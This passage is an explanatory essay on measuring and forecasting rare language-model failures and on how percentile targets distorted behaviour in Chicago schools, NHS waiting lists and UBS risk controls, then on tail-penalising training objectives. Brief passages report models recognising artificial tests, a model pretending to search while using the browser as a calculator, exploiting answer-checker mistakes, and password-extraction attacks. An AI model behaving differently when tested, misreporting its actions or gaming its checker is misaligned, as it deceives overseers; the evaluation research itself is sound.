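Testers who cannot run millions of random inputs can use an adversarial search, which changes a prompt repeatedly until the model fails. This proves that a failure exists, but Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that it does not show how likely the failure is. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) add in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice and miss others because it tries the wrong inputs.

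Asking a model the same question many times can sometimes reveal harmful answers that a single try misses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them when it answered each once, always choosing the most likely next token. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, at least one answer was harmful for 74% of requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and with so many answers even a tiny error rate could inflate these shares. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests, even if every answer were harmless.

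Importance sampling makes failures common during the test and then corrects for having done so. Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activations to make it less safe, draw $k$ answers $x_i$ from the altered model, and calculate

$$\hat p=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{altered}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $h(x_i)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose 50 of 500 answers are harmful, and each is a thousand times less likely under the original model. The estimate is then $50\times0.001/500$, or 1 in 10,000. Their method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, but it requires access to the model's weights.

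They also found that rewording a request could change the risk of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request, but a 19% chance with the most harmful of 25 rewordings. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about other wordings.

The same correction works for a search over inputs. Kim and colleagues learned which versions of a maths problem tend to cause failures and sampled those more often, which required up to 156 times fewer model runs than random sampling. The reduction was less than fourfold for one problem when they took a vote among only four answers, which leaves more random errors. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) found that importance sampling gave better estimates for small language models than extrapolation from the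 model's internal activations, and that both did better than random sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work for outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of rare failures in steps, using only the model's answers. They test a set of random prompts, keep the share with the worst results, generate similar prompts that are at least as bad, and repeat. If they keep the worst 10% three times, and 40% of the final set exceeds the danger level, the estimated probability is $0.1^3\times0.4$, or 0.04%. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often prompts cause extremely long answers. However, a formula picks the tokens in their prompts using another model's vocabulary, so the results allow comparisons between models but do not estimate how often users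 would see the failure.

### Forecasting failures from small tests

Jones and colleagues forecast failures that have not yet appeared in testing. For each test query, they measure the probability $p$ that the model produces the unwanted behaviour, and turn it into a score $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores,

$$\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b,$$

where $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries with a score above $\psi$, and extend it to rarer queries. Suppose the line gives a probability of $10^{-6}$ for the worst query in 100 and $10^{-4}$ for the worst in 1,000. The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast is about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

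The main test used requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. It used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for another method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

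The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude.

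Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most a thousand times larger than the evaluation, and the evaluation and deployment queries came from the same source. They did not study users who adapt their requests to the model's answers.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They forecast the highest probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. In an example they chose to show a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the highest probability among 2,050 other prompts.

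One cause of such errors is a rare kind of input missing from the test set. In another experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum told a model to keep a password secret and made 0.32% of the prompts especially strong attacks. A test set of 44 prompts contains none of these attacks about 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contains at least one. If a model's results on common inputs carry little information about its results on rare ones, no method that uses only common inputs can forecast the rare failures.

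Schwarzer and Niekum therefore fine-tuned the model to make the forecast more accurate, which cut the squared error in the password experiment about 60-fold. This training needs a safeguard, because a forecast that is too low also becomes more accurate if the model gets riskier on the test prompts. In an early version without one, the error fell, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

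Angell and colleagues report more accurate forecasts, but their test was easier. They randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests into a test set (30%) and a deployment set (70%), then used the test set to forecast the worst case in the deployment set. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and almost every request in it also had rewordings in the test set.

OpenAI instead uses real conversations with an earlier model, has the new model write the next reply, and counts instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). Models can recognise artificial tests and may respond to them differently, a problem this method also avoids. A detector flagged at least 98.9% of traditional tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations, as tests.

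For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed at least 1.5-fold after release, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Where it could be compared with OpenAI's collection of difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time, and predictions based on the prompts were right 54% of the time. Its estimates of the actual rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, they beat the assumption that nothing would change in only 11 of 20 categories. The largest error was for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments, which engineers may be able to fix.

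Williams and colleagues set the threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, which is also the rule of three's upper bound on the failure rate after 100,000 conversations without a failure. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but a system that handles a billion conversations a day would produce about 100 such failures daily. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for it, as in importance sampling, but warn that this would still miss failures that arise only from new abilities that the old conversations never use.

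## What happened in banks, schools and hospitals judged by percentiles

Companies do not usually publish a deployed AI system's training objective together with its errors for each group of users. But schools, hospitals and banks have worked under pass rates and percentile limits for decades, and economists and regulators have documented what happened. The people involved knew the rules and often cared about more than the score, so these cases are harder to interpret than an experiment on a model.

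### Pass rates in Chicago schools

A pass rate is a coverage target. A pupil just below the pass mark may pass with a little extra teaching. One far below the mark will probably fail this year whatever the teacher does, and one far above it will pass anyway. A school that wants a higher pass rate therefore gains most by concentrating on pupils near the mark.

Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach looked for this effect in Chicago's public schools in *Left Behind by Design* (2010). The No Child Left Behind Act, a US federal law from 2002, judged schools by the share of pupils who reached a proficiency standard. Neal and Schanzenbach compared fifth-graders who took the state test in 2002 with those who took it in 2001, grouping both by how well they had done in third grade. They made a similar comparison of pupils before and after a 1996 district reform.

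After both reforms, reading and maths scores rose among pupils in the middle of the range. Pupils with the lowest earlier scores did no better than before, and the evidence for those with the highest was mixed. The lowest group did not clearly lose anything, so schools seem to have been indifferent to these pupils rather than to have sacrificed them.

The gains appeared to shift with the required standard, which differed between grades and years. This is hard to explain by anything fixed about the pupils furthest behind, such as responding less to extra teaching or scoring too low for the test to measure their progress. Test scores cannot show whether teachers deliberately chose whom to help or just taught at the level of the test.

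### Waiting times in English hospitals

England's National Health Service (NHS) promises that patients will start non-urgent treatment within 18 weeks of referral. Until 2015, officials applied separate standards to patients admitted for treatment, patients treated without admission, and patients still waiting. Hakin's *NHS Performance Report* (2015) gives the official results for April 2015. HFMA's *Standard contract ‘a mixed bag’ for providers* and NHS England's *Consultation on National Variation to change RTT sanctions* (2015) are the sources for the fines.

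| Standard | Patients counted | Share required within 18 weeks | April 2015 | Fine per breach above the allowance, 2015/16 contract | Proposed from October 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | admitted for treatment that month | 90% | 87.5% | £400 | none |
| Non-admitted | treated that month without admission | 95% | 95.2% | £100 | none |
| Waiting list | everyone still waiting at the end of the month | 92% | 93.3% | £150 | £300 |

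The admitted and non-admitted standards were worse for long-waiting patients than an ordinary coverage target. A patient who had already waited 19 weeks entered these figures only when the hospital treated them, and then counted as a failure. Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients a month, and 120 people who need admission pass the 18-week mark each month. To meet the 90% standard, it can admit only 100 of them, so the backlog grows by 20 a month even though the hospital meets the standard. If it admits all 120, it scores 88% and owes £8,000.

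The waiting-list standard created the opposite incentive, since treating a long-waiting patient removed a breach. But a hospital already within its 8% allowance saved no money by doing so. A hospital over both limits paid a single £400 fine if it admitted the patient, or £150 at the end of every month the patient was still waiting. Admitting the patient was cheaper only if they would otherwise have waited through at least three more month-ends.

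In *Making waiting time standards work for patients* (2015), Sir Bruce Keogh, NHS England's medical director, recommended abolishing the admitted and non-admitted standards because a hospital got "a black mark" for treating anyone who had already waited too long. The number of people waiting over 18 weeks had fallen by almost 100,000 in the year after officials announced the waiting-list standard in 2012. When officials later suspended the admitted and non-admitted standards for a time, hospitals treated record numbers of long-waiting patients. Keogh called it absurd to have to "suspend our own waiting time targets to do what is right for patients".

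NHS England told local health commissioners not to levy fines under the admitted and non-admitted standards from April 2015. It proposed doubling the remaining fine because removing the others would have roughly halved the total financial incentive.

Keogh's figures are before-and-after comparisons with no control group, so some of the improvement may have had other causes. Still, the people who ran the targets had little reason to invent a fault in them. Some evidence also suggests that hospitals responded knowingly. In a House of Lords debate, one speaker had "no doubt" that hospitals managed their lists around the rule of one long-waiting patient for every nine others (Parallel Parliament, 2015). This explanation doesn't involve statistical models, and closer oversight of the same standards would have strengthened the wrong incentive.

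The allowance had a legitimate purpose. Some patients choose to wait longer, and Keogh wanted to let hospitals respect that choice without a penalty. Those patients' waits are like contaminated data points, because they are not failures the hospital should correct.

### A separate rule for waits of over a year

The waiting-list standard includes every patient but does not measure how long they have waited beyond the limit, so treating someone at 51 weeks removes one breach, the same as treating someone at 19 weeks. According to Findlay (2015), in *The right thing to do*, the 2015 reforms kept a separate "zero tolerance" target for waits of over a year, which exempts no share of patients.

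Counting waits of more than a year as breaches penalizes the tail, but crudely. It gives hospitals a reason to treat a patient who has waited 51 weeks before one who has waited 19. Once a patient has waited more than a year, however, the count is the same whether the wait ends at 53 weeks or 100.

In April 2015, 411 of the just over 3 million patients on the waiting list had waited more than a year, or about 1 in 7,300. By October 2025, The PMFA Journal reports, 170,759 of 7.3 million had waited that long, or about 1 in 43. The share waiting more than a year rose about 170-fold, while the share waiting more than 18 weeks rose roughly sixfold, from 6.7% to 38.3%.

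A general slowdown can produce that difference, although it looks like abandonment of the tail. Suppose new patients arrived at a steady rate and the same fraction of patients left the list each week, however long they had waited. If 6.7% had been waiting over 18 weeks, 0.04% would have been waiting over a year, and if 38.3% had been waiting over 18 weeks, 6.3% would have been waiting over a year. The actual shares waiting over a year were 0.014% and 2.3%, about a third of the expected level in both years.

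Hospitals were therefore clearing very long waits faster than this simple model predicts, both when the list was short and when it was long. The one-year rule may have contributed, but so could the ordinary practice of treating people in the order they joined the list, which would produce the same pattern without any rule.

The incentives did not prevent the overall decline. The King's Fund, a health think tank, reports that the waiting list and waiting times began rising in 2012 and that the NHS last met the 92% standard in September 2015. Performance fell rapidly during and after the pandemic. Kirby (2026) reports in *NHS likely to fall ‘a long way short’ of waiting times target* that about 65% of waits were under 18 weeks by October 2026. Kirby also cites a projection by the Health Foundation, another think tank, that on recent trends 92% of patients will be treated within 35 weeks by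 2029, which would put the 92% quantile at almost twice its target.

### UBS and the first few percent of losses

The Swiss bank UBS wrote down about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, mostly on securities backed by US mortgages and other loans. Roughly half came from collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pool many debts and divide the pool into layers, with the lowest layer taking losses first. UBS held about $50 billion of the highest layer, called super senior, which had the best credit rating and seemed almost free of risk.

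In *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*, Salmon quotes the bank's report to shareholders on how it protected the largest group of these positions. The trading desk typically bought cover for 2% to 4% of a position's face value, because past price movements suggested that losses would not exceed that. It then treated the position as fully hedged. With 4% cover on a $1 billion position, the bank would lose nothing if the value fell by 3%, but $260 million if it fell by 30%.

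By the end of 2007, these thinly hedged positions accounted for about 63% of the losses on super senior holdings, and losses on those holdings made up half of the bank's total. *UBS report lists failures in risk management* puts the write-downs for that year at $18.7 billion, so the thinly hedged positions lost close to $6 billion.

The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) describes how the positions went unnoticed. Risk staff regarded them as "VaR neutral", meaning they added nothing to the bank's measured value-at-risk. Reports to senior managers showed only what remained after hedging, so a position with 2–4% cover did not appear. Most business lines had no limit on the face value of their holdings. Such a limit would have reduced the damage even with the wrong risk estimate.

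The bank's directors set ambitious profit targets for its investment bank but kept a conservative limit on risk, and the bank repeatedly rejected requests for higher limits. Positions with no measured risk could grow without using up that limit, but each earned little, so the desk needed a large volume of them to make a worthwhile profit.

This is what one would expect from a trader who deliberately sought losses that VaR does not count, like the investor in Basak and Shapiro's model who leaves the costliest states uninsured. But the Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks just for larger bonuses, or that risk staff had seen the danger and looked away. The desk also kept adding super senior positions in the second quarter of 2007, when someone who understood the danger would have been selling. However, the Commission relied partly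 on the bank's own investigation, and it is easier to establish what people reported than what they suspected.

Bad models explain much of the loss. The bank had based its VaR and stress tests on data from five fairly good years, and staff had discarded harsher assumptions as unrealistic. Risk staff also relied on the top credit rating, although losses can quickly use up the lower layers of a CDO in a falling market. Some other super senior positions were insured by specialist insurers, but the bank overlooked that these insurers were more likely to fail if the CDOs lost value.

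UBS managers also did not question the stress tests enough, and no one gave them a single total for the bank's subprime exposure. The bank's research analysts published plenty of evidence that the mortgage market was deteriorating, but even they did not expect the top-rated securities to suffer, so listening to them might not have been enough. UBS paid its staff for short-term profit, which gave them less reason to look for the flaw.

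The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS had believed their own models and kept the layers that seemed safest, but it blamed the crisis on human action and inaction rather than "computer models gone haywire". Acharya, Cooley and colleagues argue that large financial institutions manufactured tail risks without holding enough capital against them. The outcome at UBS fits that description, but the Swiss findings are evidence against a deliberate plan at the bank.

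### From value-at-risk to expected shortfall

Regulators also used VaR to set the capital that banks had to hold against trading losses. In 2012 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulators, proposed replacing it with CVaR, also called expected shortfall. According to Herdegen and colleagues, the Committee did so partly because VaR fails to capture tail risk, and judged that the benefits of the change outweighed the practical difficulties. Another familiar objection was that VaR is not subadditive.

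The final standard replaces VaR at the 99% level with expected shortfall over the worst 2.5% of outcomes. For normally distributed losses, the two measures are almost equal, with VaR at 2.33 standard deviations and expected shortfall at 2.34. They can differ greatly for a position like those at UBS, such as the $1 billion position with 4% cover, if its value either falls by 30% or falls by too little to exhaust the cover.

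| Probability the model gives to a 30% fall | VaR, 99% | Expected shortfall, worst 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8% | 0 | $83 million |
| 2% | $260 million | $208 million |

Expected shortfall accounts for the 0.8% chance of the fall, which VaR misses. If the model assigns the fall zero probability, as UBS's estimates from good years effectively did, both measures are zero. A better risk measure would therefore not have saved the bank unless someone had also added a worse scenario to the model.

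No sensible capital rule could require protection against every loss. Herdegen and colleagues point out that a bank that could never fail would have to charge its customers prohibitively high fees or pay very low interest. Regulators accept some chance of default to avoid those costs, but that doesn't justify ignoring how much the bank would lose.

Adoption of the new market-risk rules has been slow. Canada and Japan had brought them in by the spring of 2024. In June 2025 the European Commission decided to postpone the EU's version to January 2027, its second one-year delay. British regulators had already moved their start date to January 2027, and in July 2025 they proposed a further year's delay for banks that use their own models. US regulators published a proposal in July 2023 and announced in 2024 that they would revise it.

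### How people differ from a training algorithm

People can change what a target counts. Ambulance crews in England had eight minutes to reach the most urgent calls, and Keogh found that in its haste to meet this target, the service wrongly classified many non-urgent calls as urgent. This sent out vehicles unnecessarily and left them unavailable for life-threatening cases. A model that trains on a fixed dataset cannot relabel its examples in this way, but a language model that learns by trial and error can do something similar by exploiting mistakes in the program that checks its answers.

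A score can also change because the mix of cases changes, even if nobody has responded to the score. Emergency departments had to admit or discharge 95% of patients within four hours. Keogh warned that if patients with minor problems went to a local doctor instead, a department's results would look worse even though its care had not changed. Similarly, adding easy cases to a test set can make an unchanged model look better.

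Most people also have motives that the score leaves out. A doctor may treat a patient who has waited 30 weeks and accept the fine, and a teacher may spend an afternoon with a pupil who has no chance of passing. Such motives can make the harm in schools and hospitals smaller than the formula would predict. In a bank, pay for short-term profit can increase the harm. For a learner, any pressure to do well on ignored inputs has to come from its objective or the rest of its training.

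Gradient-based training makes small changes to the parameters, each of which lowers the measured loss on the current examples. It can exploit the objective without understanding it, so the absence of bad intent at UBS is no reassurance about models. But ordinary training doesn't plan ahead the way a hospital manager does when postponing an operation to protect this month's figures, and it will usually miss an advantage that requires the score to get worse first. It may therefore not abandon some inputs that a calculating person would.

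## Objectives that add a penalty for the tail

Under a quantile or trimmed objective, a model can give up on an input without penalty. The remedies add a penalty, and they differ mainly in how it grows with the loss. A steeply rising penalty protects a genuine minority well, but for the same reason it lets a mistyped number do more damage.

### A fixed price for each dropped input

Suppose the learner may drop any inputs it likes, at a price $c$ each. If $D$ is the set of dropped inputs and $|D|$ is their number, the lowest possible total is

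$$\min_{D}\Big\{\sum_{i\notin D}\ell_i+c\,|D|\Big\}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(\ell_i,\,c).$$

The two sides are equal because the learner can treat each input separately, keeping it if its loss is below $c$ and dropping it otherwise. The right-hand side is a capped loss. She, Wang and Shen (2021) prove this equivalence for a wide range of losses in *Gaining Outlier Resistance with Progressive Quantiles*. They also prove that the best model under a capped loss is a best model under the trimmed objective that drops the same number of inputs. With a penalty, however, that number depends on the data.

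In the two-group example with one shared prediction, the learner has two sensible options. It can predict 0 and drop the minority, for an average penalty of $0.05c$, or predict 0.5 and keep everyone, for an average loss of 4.75. Dropping the minority gives the lower objective until the penalty $c$ reaches 95. This threshold is higher than each minority member's own loss of 90.25 because keeping the minority also adds 0.25 to the loss of each majority member, or 4.75 per minority member.

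When the penalty is above 95, the learner stops abandoning the minority, but the result is only what the mean would have given, and raising the penalty further changes nothing. The necessary penalty also grows with the size of the failure. If the minority's correct value is 1,000, the penalty must exceed 950,000. A penalty of 100 is therefore enough when the correct value is 10 but not when it is 1,000.

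That is harmful when the minority is genuine but useful when the large losses are errors. In the earlier data, 90% of records have a correct value of 0, 5% have a correct value of 10, and 5% are typing errors at 1,000. Any penalty between about 95 and 949,000 per dropped record makes the learner drop the typing errors and keep the minority. The designer does not need to know how many errors there are, only that their losses are far larger than those of genuine cases.

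Outside such a clear-cut example, the penalty for dropping an example is harder to set. Pitsoulis and Zioutas call their method very sensitive to it, and She and colleagues prefer to fix the number of dropped examples because that is easier to specify. Pitsoulis and Zioutas also set a lower penalty for dropping examples with unusual inputs, since a cluster of these can pull the fitted line towards itself and go undetected. But patients with a rare condition may have unusual inputs too, and a designer who wanted to protect them would set a higher penalty. The identity above still holds if each input has its own penalty, so the penalty could reflect the harm of a failure.

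A capped loss can also leave training stuck. Suppose the model can make separate predictions for the two groups, the cap is 50, and the minority's prediction starts at 0. Its uncapped loss is 100, so its capped loss stays at 50 until the prediction passes about 2.9. The best prediction is still 10, but the gradient at the starting point is zero, so gradient-based training does not move the prediction. The $1-p$ loss for language models has a similar weakness, since its gradient almost vanishes for very unlikely tokens.

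She and her colleagues add a small term that happens to help with this. They give each dropped example its own correction $\gamma_i$, which can cancel its error, and add a penalty of $\tfrac{\nu}{2}\gamma_i^2$. For squared errors, the best correction leaves a dropped example with $\nu/(1+\nu)$ of its ordinary loss. They often set $\nu$ to 0.0001, mainly to keep the calculation stable. In theory this is enough to end indifference, but it is far too small to prevent sacrifice.

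### Paying to abstain

A model still produces an output for an input that was dropped during training. For example, a patient whose record the learner dropped still gets a dose, which may be badly wrong, and nobody gets a warning.

If the model can decline to answer and take a penalty $c$ instead, the loss on each case is again the smaller of $\ell$ and $c$, but declined cases now go to someone else. The penalty can then represent a real quantity, such as a doctor's time. Suppose the model can recognise the minority in the two-group example but cannot make a separate prediction for it, and each referral adds a penalty of 20. Referring the whole minority gives an average loss of 1, compared with 4.75 for the best shared prediction.

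The model can't know its loss on a new case in advance, so it has to estimate the loss and refer the case when the estimate exceeds the penalty for referring. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for a referral, the model should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. It will still answer cases in which it is confidently wrong. A group that the model always refers may also wait longer. If the people who take over make mistakes too, the referral penalty should account for those mistakes.

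### Charging for the size of the excess

To make severity count, the designer can keep the 90% quantile and add a charge for how far losses exceed it:

$$J_k=q(0.9)+k\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell-q(0.9),\,0)\big].$$

The average covers all inputs, and those with losses below the quantile contribute zero. Each loss in the tail therefore has $k$ times the weight it has in the mean.

In the two-group example, the quantile is the majority's loss, $w^2$, for any $w$ up to 5. Only the minority exceeds it, so the average excess is

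$$0.05\big[(w-10)^2-w^2\big]=5-w.$$

Up to $w=5$, the score is $w^2+k(5-w)$, and its slope, $2w-k$, is zero at $w=k/2$. Above $w=5$, the majority has the larger loss, so no loss exceeds the quantile and the score rises as $w^2$. The score is therefore lowest at $w=k/2$ for $k$ up to 10, and at $w=5$ for larger $k$.

| Weight $k$ | Best $w$ | Loss of the 95% | Loss of the 5% | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
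| 0 (90% quantile) | 0 | 0 | 100 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 90.25 | 4.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 81 | 5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 56.25 | 8.75 |
| 10 (CVaR) | 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

At $k=10$ the score is exactly CVaR over the worst 10%, by the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev. For smaller weights it is a mixture:

$$J_k=\Big(1-\frac{k}{10}\Big)\,\mathrm{VaR}_{0.9}+\frac{k}{10}\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.9}.$$

With the penalty, the best prediction depends on how large the tail's errors are. If the minority's correct value is $d$, the best prediction is $w=kd/20$, so raising $d$ from 10 to 1,000 multiplies the prediction by 100. Basak and Shapiro's expected-loss limit has a similar effect. If the model can make separate predictions for the minority and the majority, the best prediction for the minority is $d$ for any positive $k$.

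For $k$ below 10, the score still contains a quantile, which is hard to minimise. A designer can avoid this by letting the learner choose the threshold $v$ too. For $k$ above 1, minimising $v+k\,\mathbb{E}[\max(\ell-v,0)]$ over $v$ gives CVaR over the worst $1/k$ of inputs, so $k=5$ protects the worst fifth. In the two-group example, this version gives the same predictions as in the table, but only because the majority's losses are all equal. For poorly modelled tails, Sarykalin and colleagues suggest another compromise, mixed CVaR, which weights parts of the loss distribution differently.

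The right weight depends on how likely the tail is to be genuine. Suppose the designer assigns probability $\pi$ to the 5% being real people, and otherwise they are typing errors whose correct value is 0. The expected true loss is lowest at $w=\pi/2$, which corresponds to $k=\pi$. A designer who is 30% sure that the group is real and wants to minimize the average loss should therefore use a weight of $k=0.3$. A weight above 1 makes sense only if the designer also thinks that a loss to the minority matters more than the same loss to the majority.

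### Which cases a penalty rescues

Charging for severity can change which cases the optimiser gives up, instead of ending abandonment. Föllmer and Leukert (2000), in *Efficient hedging*, return to the option seller who cannot afford a full hedge. If the seller owes $H$ and ends with $V$, they minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\max(H-V,\,0))^p\big]$$

for a given amount of starting capital. As $p$ approaches zero, every shortfall costs the same whatever its size, which is quantile hedging. At $p=1$ the cost is proportional to the shortfall, and above 1 it rises faster.

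Suppose the seller owes $10 in half of all cases, $100 in another 10%, and nothing otherwise. Hedging today costs 50 cents per dollar owed in the first kind of case and 8 cents per dollar owed in the second. A full hedge costs $13, but the seller has only $8.

| What the seller minimises | Shortfall when owing 10 | Shortfall when owing 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of any shortfall ($p\to0$) | 0 | at least 62.5 |
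| Average shortfall ($p=1$) | 10 | 0 |
| Average squared shortfall ($p=2$) | 8.9 | 7.1 |
| Largest shortfall ($p\to\infty$) | 8.6 | 8.6 |

When the penalty is proportional to the shortfall, the seller covers the large debt and abandons the small one completely. The same reversal appears in Föllmer and Leukert's example of a call option. Quantile hedging leaves the seller uncovered above a certain share price, while minimising the average shortfall leaves the seller uncovered below a certain price. Only a penalty that rises faster than the shortfall makes the seller spread the shortfall across both cases. Kim and Sin (2013), in *Efficient hedging in general Black-Scholes model*, derive the corresponding strategies for shares whose growth rate and volatility change over time.

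The shape of the loss matters in the same way for a trained model. Squared error rises faster than distance, which is why $w$ moved gradually with $k$ in the table above. With absolute error, the score for $w$ up to 5 is $w+k(0.5-0.1w)$. When $k$ is below 10, this score rises with $w$, so the best prediction stays at 0 and the penalty does not help the minority.

### Limits at several depths of the tail

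CVaR averages loss over the tail, so it can hide very large losses on a few inputs. Suppose one model has a loss of 25 on each of its worst 10% of inputs, while another has a loss of 250 on 1% of inputs and zero on the rest. CVaR over the worst 10% is 25 for both.

Burzoni, Munari and Wang (2020), in *Adjusted Expected Shortfall*, deal with this by looking at several tails at once. For chosen levels $\beta_i$ and allowances $r_i$, a simple version of their measure is

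$$\max_i\big\{\mathrm{CVaR}_{\beta_i}-r_i\big\}.$$

With an allowance of zero for the worst 10% and 50 for the worst 1%, the first model still scores 25, but the second scores 200. Their own example compares two normally distributed losses, one with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.125, the other with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Both have an expected shortfall of 1.33 over the worst 1%. Adding the worst 0.25% with an allowance of 0.1 raises the second loss's score to 1.45 and leaves the first at 1.33.

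They also compared the two measures on daily returns of two US share indices from 1999 to 2020. The adjusted measure stayed close to ordinary expected shortfall most of the time but was visibly higher around 2000, in 2008 and in early 2020. They suggest that a regulator could add limits deep in the tail and relax the basic limit, to avoid penalising firms that are careful about extreme losses.

Allowances can also prevent gains from masking losses. For the earlier position that loses $\lambda$ with 4% probability and otherwise gains $5\lambda$, CVaR over the worst 5% is negative however large $\lambda$ is. Over the worst 1% it is $\lambda$, so with an allowance $r$ the adjusted measure turns positive once $\lambda$ exceeds $r$. Herdegen and colleagues report that suitable adjustments make both VaR and expected shortfall sensitive to large losses. But gains could still mask a loss with a probability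 well below 1% unless the designer added a limit for an even smaller tail. *Risk measures based on target risk profiles* (2024) extends the construction to other families of risk measures.

For a trained model, each deeper limit needs more test data, because it averages over fewer cases.

### Discarding suspected errors before protecting the tail

A different approach is to discard the very highest losses as likely errors, and then protect the highest of those that remain. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, do this in every training step:

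1. Take a batch of $n$ examples and compute their losses.
2. Set aside the share $\varepsilon$ with the highest losses.
3. Compute CVaR over the worst share $\alpha$ of the rest.
4. Adjust the model to lower that number.

With the losses sorted from lowest to highest and $m$ of them set aside, the score is

$$\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha\,(n-m)}\sum_{i=1}^{n-m}\max(\ell_{(i)}-\eta,\,0)\Big\}.$$

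A second version, called the $\chi^2$ version, replaces CVaR with a measure that squares the excess over $\eta$, so the highest remaining losses get the most weight. The method chooses which examples to drop separately in each batch, so no example is permanently removed from the dataset.

The result depends heavily on how much the objective discards. Here is the score with CVaR over the worst 10%, for the data in which 5% of the values are genuine values of 10 and another 5% are typing errors of 1,000.

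| Share discarded | Best prediction | Loss of the genuine 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 240,100 |
| 4% | 104 | 8,867 |
| 5% | 5 | 25 |
| 8% | 2.2 | 61 |
| 10% | 0 | 100 |

Discarding exactly the errors gives the minority a much better result than plain trimming or CVaR alone. Discarding slightly too little is far worse here than discarding slightly too much, because CVaR gives the remaining errors ten times their ordinary weight. But discarding 10% also removes the minority from the objective, so a penalty on the remaining tail can't help it.

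A group smaller than the discarded share is therefore at risk whenever its losses are higher than those of the errors. Zhai and colleagues prove a limit on the worst-group loss, but it is weak for small groups. If the root-mean-square loss on clean data is at most $\sigma$ and the smallest group makes up a share $\alpha$, the group's average loss is at most the larger of three times the DORO score and

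$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}.$$

Even without the theorem, the group's average loss cannot exceed $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$, since the overall figure would otherwise be above $\sigma$. The theorem improves on this bound only when the group is more than about nine times the size of the discarded share, which means larger than about 9% if the method discards 1%.

They also prove that some failure is unavoidable, because the same data can contain either errors or a genuine minority, as in the earlier example with two readings.

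### How DORO performed

Zhai and colleagues first showed that errors can explain why tail-focused training often disappoints. They took 5,049 training records from COMPAS, the US criminal-justice dataset, and trained a small network to minimize the mean loss. They then removed the 200 records with the highest losses and trained a new network on the rest, repeating this for five rounds until they had removed 1,000 records.

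On the original data, both CVaR and the $\chi^2$ objective had lower average and worst-group accuracy than ordinary training, and their accuracy was unstable during training. On the 4,049 remaining records, both became accurate and stable. When the researchers then flipped 20% of the labels, ordinary training lost little accuracy, but the tail-focused methods became much worse again.

The label flips are good evidence that errors harm these methods. The removals are harder to interpret, because nobody checked whether the 1,000 records were wrong. Even the best models in the study predicted reoffending correctly for only about 70% of people, so many of the removed records may be accurate records of people who did something unexpected. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may have removed good records and kept bad ones.

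They then tested DORO on COMPAS and two larger datasets. CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of faces, and the task is to recognise blond hair. CivilComments has 269,038 online comments, and the task is to recognise toxic ones. The table gives accuracy in percent. COMPAS has four overlapping groups, and the others have 16 each.

| Training | COMPAS, average | COMPAS, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group |
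|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 69.3 | 68.8 | 95.0 | 53.9 | 92.0 | 64.6 |
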